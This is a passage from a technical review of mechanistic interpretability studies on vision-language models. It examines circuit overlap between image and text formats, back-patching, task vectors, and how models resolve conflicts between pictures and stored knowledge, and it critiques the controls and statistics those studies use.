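An overlap of 12% would mean little if two searches on text prompts alone gave a similar figure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in five text-only Pythia models, using a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were and ran the search three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

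The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules with separate groups of components, and the tests distinguished the two groups.

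Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend tests like the exchange experiment, so their results support treating the query and generation circuits as equivalent. Their results also suggest a missing control, which is to search for the text circuit twice, on separate halves of the text prompts. An overlap of 90% between those two circuits would make the 12% overlap between formats remarkable, while an overlap of 20% would mean that most of the apparent difference comes from the search. The Pythia study used a different search method and didn't examine token positions, so its results can't be used as this baseline for VLMs.

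It also raises a question about the 80% threshold. Keeping a component with all its outgoing connections, instead of only those the search selected, inflated circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues selected whole components, so their circuits may include many connections that the search never tested.

### Copying late image vectors into earlier layers

The failed exchange at the data positions led Nikankin and colleagues to ask how image tokens differ from the corresponding text. At each layer ℓ, they found the most similar text token for every image token and averaged the similarities:

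alignment(ℓ) = average over image tokens v of maxₜ cos(h(v, ℓ), h(t, ℓ))

Here h(v, ℓ) and h(t, ℓ) are the activations of image token v and text token t. Alignment rose slowly with depth. The researchers suspected that image tokens become similar to text only after later positions have taken information from them.

To make the later vectors available sooner, they used back-patching. They ran the model on an image prompt, saved the vectors of all image tokens at a late layer, and ran the same prompt again with those vectors inserted at an earlier layer. The remaining layers then processed them as usual. They also tried this with blocks of three or five neighbouring layers.

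Back-patching with the best layers for each model and task raised accuracy on image prompts by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that result the average would be about 3.7. Gains on facts were only 0.3 to 2.4 points. On counting, Pixtral was already more accurate with images than with text, and back-patching widened that gap.

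Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, since they pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, whose data tokens are text-like from the start. In roughly 79% of cases, accuracy rose less than with images. They infer that having text-like vectors in earlier layers matters more than the extra processing.

This control is weak because accuracy on the text prompts often had little room to improve. Qwen and Gemma already answered about 99% of the arithmetic correctly in text, so back-patching could add only about one point there, while on images it had far more errors to correct. The comparison also covers every combination of layers, so a patch that slightly lowers image accuracy counts in favour of the explanation if it lowers text accuracy more. On facts, where all three models had plenty of room to improve in text,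 the control beat back-patching on images in over half of the combinations for Qwen and Gemma. The comparison would be fairer with text prompts hard enough that both formats start at the same accuracy.

Repeating the back-patch up to ten times lowered accuracy after the first round in all but one case. Adding more processing doesn't help indefinitely, but the researchers had chosen the layers for a single round, so the result is weak evidence about whether one extra pass helps.

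### Choosing the best layers

Nikankin and colleagues held out a quarter of the prompts to evaluate their circuits, but they do not describe a similar split for back-patching. They tried many settings and reported the best one for each model and task, apparently measuring the gain on the same prompts they used to choose the setting. The reported gains are therefore likely to be too high.

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the reported search ranges allow 13 source layers, 15 destination layers and three block sizes, or 585 settings. The actual search was probably wider, because seven of the 15 best settings fall outside these ranges. One of the seven moves vectors from layer 11 to layer 7 of the model's 28 layers, which also fits poorly with the idea that the useful vectors come from late in the model.

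To estimate roughly how much this selection could matter, suppose a useless patch changes 40 of the 383 counting answers, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The standard deviation of the net gain is √40 ≈ 6.3 answers, or 1.7 points. The best of 100 independent patches like this would gain about 4 points by luck, roughly what Qwen gained on counting. Patches at neighbouring layers have similar effects, so the real bias is probably smaller.

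Selecting the best patch can't easily explain the larger gains, such as Pixtral's on sentiment. It also seems too weak to explain the gains on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, where accuracy rose by 3.2 points in Qwen, 4.0 in Pixtral and 4.6 in Gemma. With the same proportion of random changes, luck would add only about 1.5 points to the best of 100 patches. Back-patching probably helps, but the reason is much less certain, especially as VQAv2 has no text versions to serve as a control.

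### Do image tokens become text-like too late?

*LatentLens* (2026) compares each image token with the vectors of words in context instead of using the output layer. Similarity typically increased with depth, which offers some support for the measured rise in alignment, but the results also suggest that image tokens have readable content much earlier. For a patch of a church tower, the method found close matches such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, whereas the logit lens gave a few readable words only late in the model. *Process then Retrieve* cites evidence that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text vectors from its later layers. Nikankin and colleagues compared both formats at the same layer, which would miss this early resemblance.

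The depth at which images and text mix also varies between models. *Through the LENS* (2026) divided residual-stream activations into thousands of local clusters and called a cluster mixed if images and text each supplied more than 20% of its activations. In LLaVA, the number of mixed clusters rose from 0 at layer 8 to 472 at layer 29. In a second model, mixed clusters were most common early on, with 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27.

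There is better evidence that late image tokens have little influence on the answer. In PaliGemma, *Process then Retrieve* copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the reverse of back-patching. Copying image-token activations hardly changed the output distribution (a KL divergence of 0.20, where 0 means no change), but copying text-token activations changed it greatly (34.23). The researchers conclude that image tokens barely change between those layers. Another explanation is that the last token already holds the image information needed for the answer, so later changes to the image tokens have no effect.

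*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-Next models. Replacing part of the computation at image tokens reduced accuracy only slightly over many early and late layers, but much more when the replacement extended into the middle layers. This fits the claim that late image vectors arrive too late to be useful, but it doesn't show that the same vectors would be better inputs for early layers.

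### Task vectors that work in both formats

If the end of the prompt works similarly in both formats, an activation from a text prompt should be usable in an image prompt. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* using task vectors, which are activations that summarise the task the model should do. They showed a model five text examples of a task, such as matching countries to their capitals ("Greece : Athens"). They saved the activation at the token just before an answer would begin, then inserted it at the same layer and position in a prompt containing only a picture of a flag. If the model named the capital, the vector had conveyed the task.

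The six tasks asked for a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. The researchers used 30 validation items per task to choose one layer per model, then measured accuracy on 100 others. Using separate items avoids the selection problem in the back-patching results. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the task vector | Format of the new item | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
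|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples | Text | 59 | 34 | 65 |
| Text examples | Image | 32 | 31 | 51 |
| Image examples | Text | not tested | 25 | 42 |
| Image examples | Image | not tested | 20 | 31 |

Without any examples, the models scored 0–1% on images. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. Putting the text examples in the prompt before the image worked less well than using the single vector derived from them. It scored only 9–18%, often because the model captioned the picture or repeated its input.

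Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only language models that LLaVA and Idefics2 were built on. These worked slightly better on images than the VLMs' own vectors, with 37% for LLaVA and 52% for Idefics2. The text-only models had never received an image, so their vectors can't contain anything visual. They tell the VLM to name a capital, and the VLM still has to recognise the flag from the image tokens. **Task vectors are therefore evidence that the formats share a representation of the task, not of what is in the picture.**

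This is compatible with the low circuit overlap because later components receive only the sum of what earlier ones added to the residual stream. Suppose one head adds the direction for "three" when the input is a list of words, and another adds the same direction when the input is a picture of three cups. A later head that turns this direction into the answer "3" works equally well in both cases. In the overlap score, the first two heads would count as different components and the later head as shared. If separate processes converge in this way, overlap should be greater near the answer.

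Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the activations at a middle layer of Idefics2, where task vectors grouped by task, while the vectors for the examples grouped by format. When they applied the logit lens to the task vectors for capitals, the top word was "headquarters" in both formats. The transfer results are stronger evidence than these similarities, because activations can be similar for unrelated reasons. Even task vectors for mismatched tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.58.

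### Shared heads and neurons

The amount of sharing depends heavily on what researchers count. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found that VLMs and related text-only maths models share many active neurons on reasoning tasks. This is compatible with an 18% overlap between circuits, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. The models compared also often derive from the same base model, which could explain some of the shared neurons.

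Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that locate evidence in long mixtures of text and images in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* They scored each head by its attention from the question tokens to the evidence, then subtracted its score when the question was just "N/A". In six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the top text heads and top image heads partly overlapped. Of the 58 top text heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B.

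Masking these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its scores on two sets of questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7% and from 71.2% to 8.9%. Masking random heads lowered the scores less, to 32.2% and 52.6%.

The most useful comparison for the matched-text control used a sentence as evidence, either typed into the prompt or rendered as an image. The model used mostly the same heads for both, even though the rendered sentence entered through image tokens. Much of the difference between "text" and "image" heads may therefore depend on what the picture shows. This agrees with the exchange experiment, where the components at the query positions worked in either format. Printed arithmetic problems still needed different components at the data positions, so the model may process printed and typed words differently but retrieve them in much the same way.

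### Does the text carry the same information as the image?

The matched-text control assumes that the image and the text contain the same information. Ordinary captions often omit a detail the task requires, such as a strawberry's colour. When they do, comparing circuits cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the missing detail.

A text prompt can also include information that the model must infer from an image. In the facts task, the text prompt names Dennis Rodman and asks which sport he plays, while the image prompt shows his photograph, so the model first has to recognise him. Some components in the image circuit may therefore belong to this recognition step, even if both formats use the same components to get from the person to the sport. A fairer text version would describe him without naming him, though few descriptions identify a person as well as a photograph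 does.

In the task-vector results, text examples produced better vectors than image examples even when the new item was an image. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors in the extra step of recognizing the image add noise. If the model mistakes one flag for another, the example in effect pairs a country with the wrong capital. In a few informal tests, they made the text harder than the images by describing logos or cartoon characters in words and asking for their names. The model then had to recognize the item from the text, and vectors from image examples worked well.

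Image and text versions of a task can also differ in difficulty even when they contain the same information. The counting images and word lists given to Pixtral contain similar numbers of objects, but it scored 66.1% on the images and 49.3% on the lists. The hand-checked images may have been the easier ones, or Pixtral may be poor at keeping count in a list. In either case, its circuits for the two versions could differ because one version is harder.

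Rendering a sentence as an image gives the closest match between the two formats because the words are identical. But this tests how a model reads, and it may recognise objects in a different way. For ordinary pictures, researchers can at least check the match by having one group of people answer from the picture and another from the text, then keeping only the items on which both groups agree. They can also give the model both versions at once. If adding the text to the picture raises accuracy, the model got information from the text that it hadn't obtained from the image, so the comparison includes a difference in what the model knows as well as in how it processes the two formats.

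## Evidence from images that contradict what the model knows

Posing one task in two formats shows how much of the machinery they share. It doesn't show whether an answer about an ordinary picture came from the picture. A picture of a blue strawberry can, because the visual answer and the prior answer are different words. Researchers can apply the logit lens to the last token at each layer ℓ and calculate

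d(ℓ) = score("blue") − score("red")

If d(ℓ) is positive, the visual answer is ahead at that layer. If it is negative, the prior answer is ahead.

The answer that conflicts with the image can also come from a statement in the prompt, such as "This strawberry is red" next to a picture of a blue one. This differs from a conflict with stored knowledge because the statement occupies tokens that attention heads can attend to and researchers can patch, whereas stored knowledge is in the model's weights and has no position in the prompt. The statement may also deserve some trust, because the user might know something that the picture doesn't show.

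### "This strawberry" and "most strawberries"

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models two kinds of question about the pictures in Visual CounterFact: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The table gives the percentage of colour questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", false colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", false colour |
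|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models reported false colours almost as accurately as ordinary ones, but they did badly when they had to ignore the picture to answer. Size questions gave a similar result. When the picture reversed the usual sizes, accuracy on "most" questions fell to 32% for LLaVA-Next and 23% for Qwen2-VL. Guessing between the two objects would score 50%, so the models must usually have named the one that only looked larger.

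Golovanevsky and colleagues then used the logit lens on "most" questions with false pictures. They describe models that start with stored knowledge and switch to the visual answer in the middle to late layers. This fits LLaVA-Next, where the more probable of the two answers changed at least once across the layers for 58% of the colour pictures. It fits Qwen2-VL (25%) and Janus-Pro (11%) less well. Janus-Pro got 57% of these questions wrong, so in most of its errors the more probable answer never changed. A higher probability for one answer in the early layers is also weak evidence, because the output layer translates early activations poorly and both words may have probabilities close to zero.

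To control the answer, the team built steering vectors from the same two questions by averaging the last token's activations for "this" and for "most", always with the false picture, and taking the difference. Adding this vector over 4 to 9 neighbouring layers shifted an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the prior to the visual answer. The opposite vector shifted only 53.4% of colour answers and 41.7% of size answers back to the prior.

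These percentages cover only questions that the model had first answered wrongly. For "this" questions, that leaves roughly 100 colour pictures per model, and the team says the errors typically involved similar hues, such as gold and orange. If the 92.5% includes those cases, some of the changes corrected a shade rather than overcoming stored knowledge. The vectors also had a larger effect than the wording they came from. Changing "most" to "this" raised LLaVA-Next's attention to the image by at most 13%, while adding the vector raised it by up to 40%. The vectors can clearly control the answer, but ordinary questions may affect the model much less.

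### Heads that bring in stored knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the components behind this choice in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They kept the picture of the blue strawberry the same and changed only the question, asking either what colour the strawberry "here" is or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. With "usually", accuracy ranged from 18% to 56%. LLaVA-NeXT scored 22%, compared with the 38% that Golovanevsky and colleagues measured with "most", so the wording may matter a good deal.

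The team copied the last token's activations from each run into the other. Patches from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse patches did. The team infers that the visual answer forms first and that stored knowledge has to override it.

They then patched single heads and selected the 2.5–4.8% whose combined effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. This percentage is weak evidence of how sparse the mechanism is, because the same cut-off would select about 4.6% of heads from any normal distribution of effects. Ablation gives better evidence. Some of the selected heads work against the patched-in answer, so the team ablated only those that promote it, 8 to 24 heads per model. This changed 68–96% of prior answers to visual ones, but only 0.8–7.5% of visual answers to prior ones.

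The team concludes that vision is the default and that prior answers need an active override. But whether an ablation flips an answer also depends on how large that answer's lead was. Suppose the visual answer, "blue", leads by 6 logits when the question contains "here", and the prior answer, "red", leads by 1 when it contains "usually". An ablation that reduces both leads by the same 2 logits will flip only "red". The prior answer plausibly has narrow leads, since most of the models usually failed to give it. Reporting the group ablation's effect on the logit difference would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the difference in leads.

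The asymmetry also depends on how the team selected the heads. To check this, they kept the question fixed, changed the picture, and searched for heads again. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when they ablated the promoting heads from each search.

| Model | Question changed: prior answers | Question changed: visual answers | Picture changed: prior answers | Picture changed: visual answers |
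|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues still describe visual answers as more robust, because even 40.6% is below 68%, but that comparison mixes two sets of heads. Within the set found by changing the picture, visual answers were more fragile than prior answers in three of the five models. Prior answers depend on a few heads, but in the Qwen and LLaVA models some visual answers also depend on particular heads.

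Models differ in how much the effect depends on a single head. In PaliGemma-3B, ablating one head changed 59% of prior answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the changes caused by ablating the whole group could not be reproduced by ablating any single head.

The team divides the heads into two kinds. Routing heads influence which information reaches the last token. In Qwen and LLaVA, the selected heads put on average 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the question contained "here". Writing heads come late in the model and add the answer itself. When the team translated the difference between a writing head's two outputs into words, the false colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the other selected heads almost never produced it, although they affected the answer.

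A search that translates each head's output into words will therefore tend to find writing heads and miss routing heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* selected heads this way, using sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. The 20 heads that most favoured visual answers put about 60% of their attention on the image, compared with about 28% for the 20 that most favoured prior answers. Both groups were concentrated in the final layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model resolves the conflict late, but the method would give the same result even if earlier routing heads had already determined the outcome.

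Lietzow and colleagues repeated their own search on pictures from the same source, with questions such as what a snowplow clears "here" and "generally". Only 17 to 33 examples per model were usable, but the search recovered 66 of the 74 promoting heads. Ablating the newly selected heads changed 38–59% of prior answers and 4–14% of visual ones, though the difference between these effects was not significant for LLaVA-NeXT. The heads are evidently not specific to colour, and may respond to the contrast between "here" and "generally", which both datasets use.

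### Visual information behind wrong answers

The opposite error is to answer "red" when asked the colour of a blue strawberry in a picture. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this error in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. They asked "What color is the strawberry?" and tracked both answers with the logit lens. Depending on the model, the visual answer took a stable lead, on average, 36% to 71% of the way through the layers. At the final layer, it was ahead for 58% to 96% of the pictures.

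They then tested whether the failures began with poor perception. For each object, they measured the distance between the activations for the false-colour picture and the ordinary one, shortly before the point where the visual answer usually became the leading one. If the model had missed the blue, this distance should have been smaller when it answered "red". The average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for failures, and in six of the ten models the two groups did not differ significantly. In seven models, they also trained probes on layers about a tenth of the way through the network. The probes distinguished the visual attribute well (AUC of at least 0.865), and their confidence was about the same for successes and failures.

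Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models detect the colour but fail to act on it. Their measurements make a complete failure of perception unlikely, but the distance they measure reflects every difference between two activations, including any caused by traces of editing. They acknowledge that the signal may come from features correlated with the colour, and suggest training probes on specific attribute labels.

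Reconstruction gives more direct evidence about what the image tokens contain. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator only on ordinary pictures to redraw each picture from a VLM's final-layer image tokens. They gave three small VLMs pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models answered almost no questions about these pictures correctly, yet 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals had the altered number of legs. A generator that had only learned what animals normally look like would have drawn the usual number.

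The leg count is therefore still present at the end of the network. But the researchers trained extra layers to extract the picture, so the result doesn't show that the last token could have obtained the count in a usable form. Image tokens in the final layer also come too late to affect the answer.

### Last-token and full-sequence patching

To test causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues saved a model's activations from the ordinary picture and inserted them while the model processed the false-colour one. They tested nine models with 100 pictures each, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the colour shown to the colour the model expected from prior knowledge, while replacing only the last token's vector changed 0–1%. They conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text models, fails in VLMs because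 visual information is spread over many image tokens.

This seems to contradict Lietzow and colleagues, who changed most answers by patching the last token. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Lietzow and colleagues | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the runs | Question | Picture |
| Constant in both runs | Picture of the blue strawberry | "What color is the strawberry?" |
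| Positions patched | Last token | All tokens, image tokens, text tokens or last token |
| Layers patched | Every layer | One layer near the crossover |
| Examples | 73–212 per model, both questions answered correctly | 100 per model, including failures |

The full-sequence result of 60–84% can't show that the crossover layer is special, because replacing every vector would have the same effect at any layer. Later layers receive only the vectors that earlier layers pass on. If a researcher replaces all of them, the model computes from that point exactly what it computed for the ordinary picture, so its first word must be the same. The figure stays below 100% because some answers weren't visual to begin with, and because the model doesn't always give the expected word for an ordinary picture. The team also emphasises that no patch ever changed an answer from "red" to "blue". This is expected,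 since the inserted activations came from pictures with no blue strawberry in them.

Patching only the image tokens is more informative because the question tokens and the last token keep any information they have already received from the blue picture. In seven of the nine models, patching the image tokens produced at least 97% of the full effect. Patching the text tokens changed no more than 2% of answers. So at this layer, the colour information that determines the answer is still mostly in the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens produced only 70% of the full effect. The team suggests that some visual information had already moved to text positions, where it could still support the answer "blue" after the image tokens changed.

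Timing explains most of the apparent contradiction. The last token needs both the kind of answer the user wants ("here" or "usually") and the colour the picture shows. Suppose the first arrives at layer 10 and the second at layer 20. Patching the last token at layer 15 can then transfer "here" or "usually", which changes the answer that later heads retrieve, but it can't transfer "blue" or "red" because the colour hasn't arrived yet. Patching at layer 25 can transfer either kind of information.

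Two studies patched the last token in LLaVA-NeXT, a 32-layer model, and got different results. Lietzow and colleagues changed half of the prior answers by inserting the last token's vector from the "here" run at layer 12. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the visual answer took the lead at layer 12.7 on average, but a last-token patch chosen from this analysis changed almost nothing. In the three models for which they name the patched layer, that layer was about two layers before the average crossover, where one would expect the last token to have little colour information to transfer.

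Last-token patching works for pictures if it is applied at a late enough layer. When Lietzow and colleagues changed the picture instead of the question, most of the effect appeared in a window that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Patching has to work at the final layer, since the model computes the next word from the last token's vector alone. The 0–1% result applies to only one layer in each model, so it is no reason to abandon the method for VLMs.

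Timing doesn't explain why patches in the other direction, from "usually" to "here", didn't change half of LLaVA-NeXT's answers until layer 31. Later layers may retrieve the question again from its tokens, which the patch leaves unchanged, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Each contrast also misses some components by design. If image tokens can't attend to the question, patching them between the "here" and "usually" runs has no effect, however much the model depends on them. When the question is fixed and only the picture changes, a head that only registers "usually" has the same output for both pictures, so the comparison misses it.

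Lietzow and colleagues propose pairing each of the two questions with each of the two pictures and looking for heads whose effect in conflict cases exceeds the sum of the separate effects. This would be an improvement, but a head that only distinguishes the questions might still qualify. Which question is asked affects the answer only when the picture and stored knowledge disagree, so such a head would also have its largest effect in those cases.

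### Which words count as the answer

The logit lens needs a list of tokens for each answer, and an incomplete list can reverse the result. Many tokenisers treat "blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a space before it as different tokens. Suppose a layer gives "blue" a score of 4 without the space and 9 with it, and gives "red" a score of 6 without the space and 5 with it. A researcher who checks only the versions without a space will find "red" ahead by 2, but one who compares the higher score for each word will find "blue" ahead by 3.

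Nooralahzadeh and colleagues checked six versions of every answer, including capitalised forms and pieces of colour codes, and used the highest score at each layer. For BLIP-2, this improved the visual answer's average rank among all tokens from 170 to 2.8. Checking only one version would have made the model seem to ignore the picture.

Even with six versions, the scores don't always match what the model writes. InternVL2-8B's final-layer scores favoured the visual answer for 58% of the pictures, but in the paper's steering experiments, its accuracy on a subset of them was 83.6% before steering. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 75% and 88.4%. The patching results agree with the higher figures, since they imply that InternVL2 gave a visual answer for about 80 of the 100 unpatched pictures.

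The claim that failures encode the picture as strongly as successes depends on how the pictures are sorted. Sorting by logit scores puts 212 of InternVL2's 493 pictures in the failure group, but an accuracy of 83.6% would mean only about 81 failures. The model may have correctly reported the colour in more than half of that group, and similar encoding would then be expected. The same calculation gives a similar result for Qwen2-VL. Sorting the pictures by the generated answer would make the comparison much stronger.

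Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say their measurements contradict an earlier claim, which they attribute to *Pixels Versus Priors*, that Qwen2-VL has a "perceptual blind spot". That paper doesn't use the phrase, and its results suggest the opposite. Qwen2-VL was the most accurate of the three models on "this" questions about false pictures, with 84% for colour and 94% for size.

Their rebuttal relies partly on Qwen2-VL ranking fifth of seven in the distance between activations for the two pictures. These distances are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of each model's activations. Janus-Pro's distance was 47 times as large as LLaVA-Next's, but LLaVA-Next's scores still favoured the visual answer for 82% of the pictures. The probe results are better evidence against a blind spot, since a probe on an early layer of Qwen2-VL distinguished the visual attribute almost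 perfectly (AUC 0.995).

### Which examples remain

Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 of the 467 pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 80 for LLaVA-NeXT, 121 and 177 for the two PaliGemma models, and 212 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The filter excludes cases where the model says "blue" when asked about strawberries in general. In those cases, the override heads might be inactive, or they might work normally but not determine the answer. Measuring their outputs on the discarded pictures would help to tell which.

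The filter also affects comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results come from the 16% of pictures on which its stored knowledge prevailed, while the 7-billion-parameter version's results come from 45%. Some of the difference between the two models' results could therefore be due to the different sets of pictures. Running the ablations only on pictures that pass the filter in both models would remove this problem.

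Li and colleagues first fine-tuned their models to follow instructions to consider or ignore an image, because the original models did so too unreliably to give enough usable pairs. They then used activation patching to locate the choice between the image and prior knowledge. In each of six models, it occurred in a narrow band of layers, whose depth varied with the architecture. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism, but a control direction found in the fine-tuned models also worked in the originals, so at least part of the mechanism probably existed before fine-tuning.

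### When the prompt contradicts the picture

Results on stored knowledge don't predict what happens when a statement in the prompt contradicts the image. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* tested such conflicts with CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset with verified answers. Qwen2.5-VL followed the image in 80.7% of cases, but LLaVA-v1.6 did so in only 9.2%. LLaVA-v1.6 is also called LLaVA-NeXT, the model that usually reported the image's false colour even when the question was about strawberries in general. This model family tends to follow the image over stored knowledge, but a written statement over the image.

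The study then replaced MLP outputs in the layers where each model settles on an answer. This flipped 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The study attributes the gap to architecture, arguing that the decision is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. But the two sets of cases aren't equivalent, because Qwen rarely followed the text and LLaVA almost always did. Qwen's text-following answers may therefore have had small margins and flipped easily. Comparing cases with similar logit differences would be fairer.

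Further tests showed that the MLPs push the model toward the language-based answer only when the conflicting text is present. Some "language" components may therefore only amplify what the prompt states, rather than store prior knowledge.

One similarity between statement conflicts and knowledge conflicts is that the model often retains the information it doesn't use. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave models an image with a contradictory caption and told them which of the two to report. Every model did worse than when it received only the relevant one. Their probes could still recover the content of both the image and the caption from the last layers, as well as whether the two agreed.

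Detecting a conflict also seems to be a separate step from resolving it. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a probe that recognised conflicts in LLaVA-OneVision-7B from the intermediate layers on. The attention patterns associated with detection and with resolution diverged at different stages of the network. Removing the conflict signal and checking the answers would show whether the model uses it.

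The two conflicts are easier to compare when the image and the text present the same content. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, one version shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert and the other describes this in a sentence. The models were told either to consider only that evidence or to ignore it. They followed these instructions far more reliably for the sentence than for the picture, and the gap widened with model size. The same content is apparently harder for the models to use or ignore on request when it is presented as an image.

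### Showing the ordinary picture as well

A model might miss an alteration because it has no ordinary image to compare it with. Sun, Tu and colleagues tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) with PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary and altered images of objects, body parts, logos and brain scans. Each model received the ordinary image alone, the altered image alone, or both with neutral labels. They classified every answer as correct, prior-following or other. The table gives results for five of the eight models. The first three columns are percentages, and the last two show the change in percentage points when the model received both images instead of the altered one alone.

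| Model | Ordinary image: correct | Altered image: correct | Altered image: prior-following | Both images: change in correct | Both images: change in prior-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | −8.0 | +6.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | +11.4 | −9.4 |

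The second image helped seven of the eight models, but none of them recovered its accuracy on ordinary images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, prior-following answers fell by 18.7 points while correct answers rose by only 10.1, so an increase in ambiguous or off-target replies accounted for nearly half of the reduction. Measuring only prior-following errors would have overstated the improvement.

Showing the model both images also changes the task, because the model has to compare them and keep track of which is which. This may be why questions about whether an object is present became harder. A control that shows two copies of the altered image would separate the benefit of seeing the ordinary version from the difficulty of handling a second image.

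In these tests, models gave the usual answer instead of the one shown in the picture far more often than they did for "this" questions in Visual CounterFact. Counting wings or checking a logo is harder than naming the colour of a large object on a white background. The prompts also differ, because Sun and colleagues deliberately drew attention to the usual answer in the text before asking the question. A model that gives the usual answer may therefore be drawing on stored knowledge, the wording of the prompt, or both. Repeating the questions without that wording would show how many of the errors come from stored knowledge alone.

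## Evidence from reading and steering representations

In the conflict experiments, researchers recovered colours and leg counts that the models had failed to report. However, a model may not use the information that researchers can extract in this way.

Some estimates of this gap are large. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) probed the layers of the language model for visual evidence. It estimates that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's on VAW, a dataset of object attributes, the model had encoded enough evidence to answer correctly. The paper derives bounds that allow for an imperfect probe, but the evidence may still be in a form that later layers can't use.

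*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) altered the part of the image that the question was about. The output stayed the same for 40–97% of samples, even when a probe on the model's vision encoder detected the alteration. Some unchanged answers may be correct, since a slightly blurred red strawberry is still red. Detecting a change is also easier than reading the answer.

For these reasons, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tests whether activations from a correctly answered input can repair a wrong answer, rather than treating high probe scores as evidence that a model has solved a task internally. In other cases, readable information does affect the output. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a linearly readable signal that marks the objects relevant to the user's request, and intervening on it changed the models' answers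 in several tasks.

### Controls for probes and steering vectors

The first three controls in the table are for probes and the last three are for steering.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the same probe on randomly reassigned labels | High scores that come from chance or from trying many probes |
| Question alone | Trains the probe on runs without the image | Labels that the wording gives away |
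| Held-out objects and wordings | Tests the probe on objects and phrasings it wasn't trained on | A probe that detects strawberries instead of the colour blue |
| Random directions of equal size | Adds random vectors of the same length | Effects that any disturbance of that size would have |
| Blank image | Steers the model while it processes a uniform picture | A push towards one answer regardless of the picture |
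| Unrelated tasks | Steers the model on questions that the vector shouldn't affect | A general change in answer habits, such as saying "yes" more often |

Shuffled labels are especially useful when a researcher tries many probes and reports the best. On 100 test items with two equally common labels, a useless probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 1,000 independent useless probes would score about 66%. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance.

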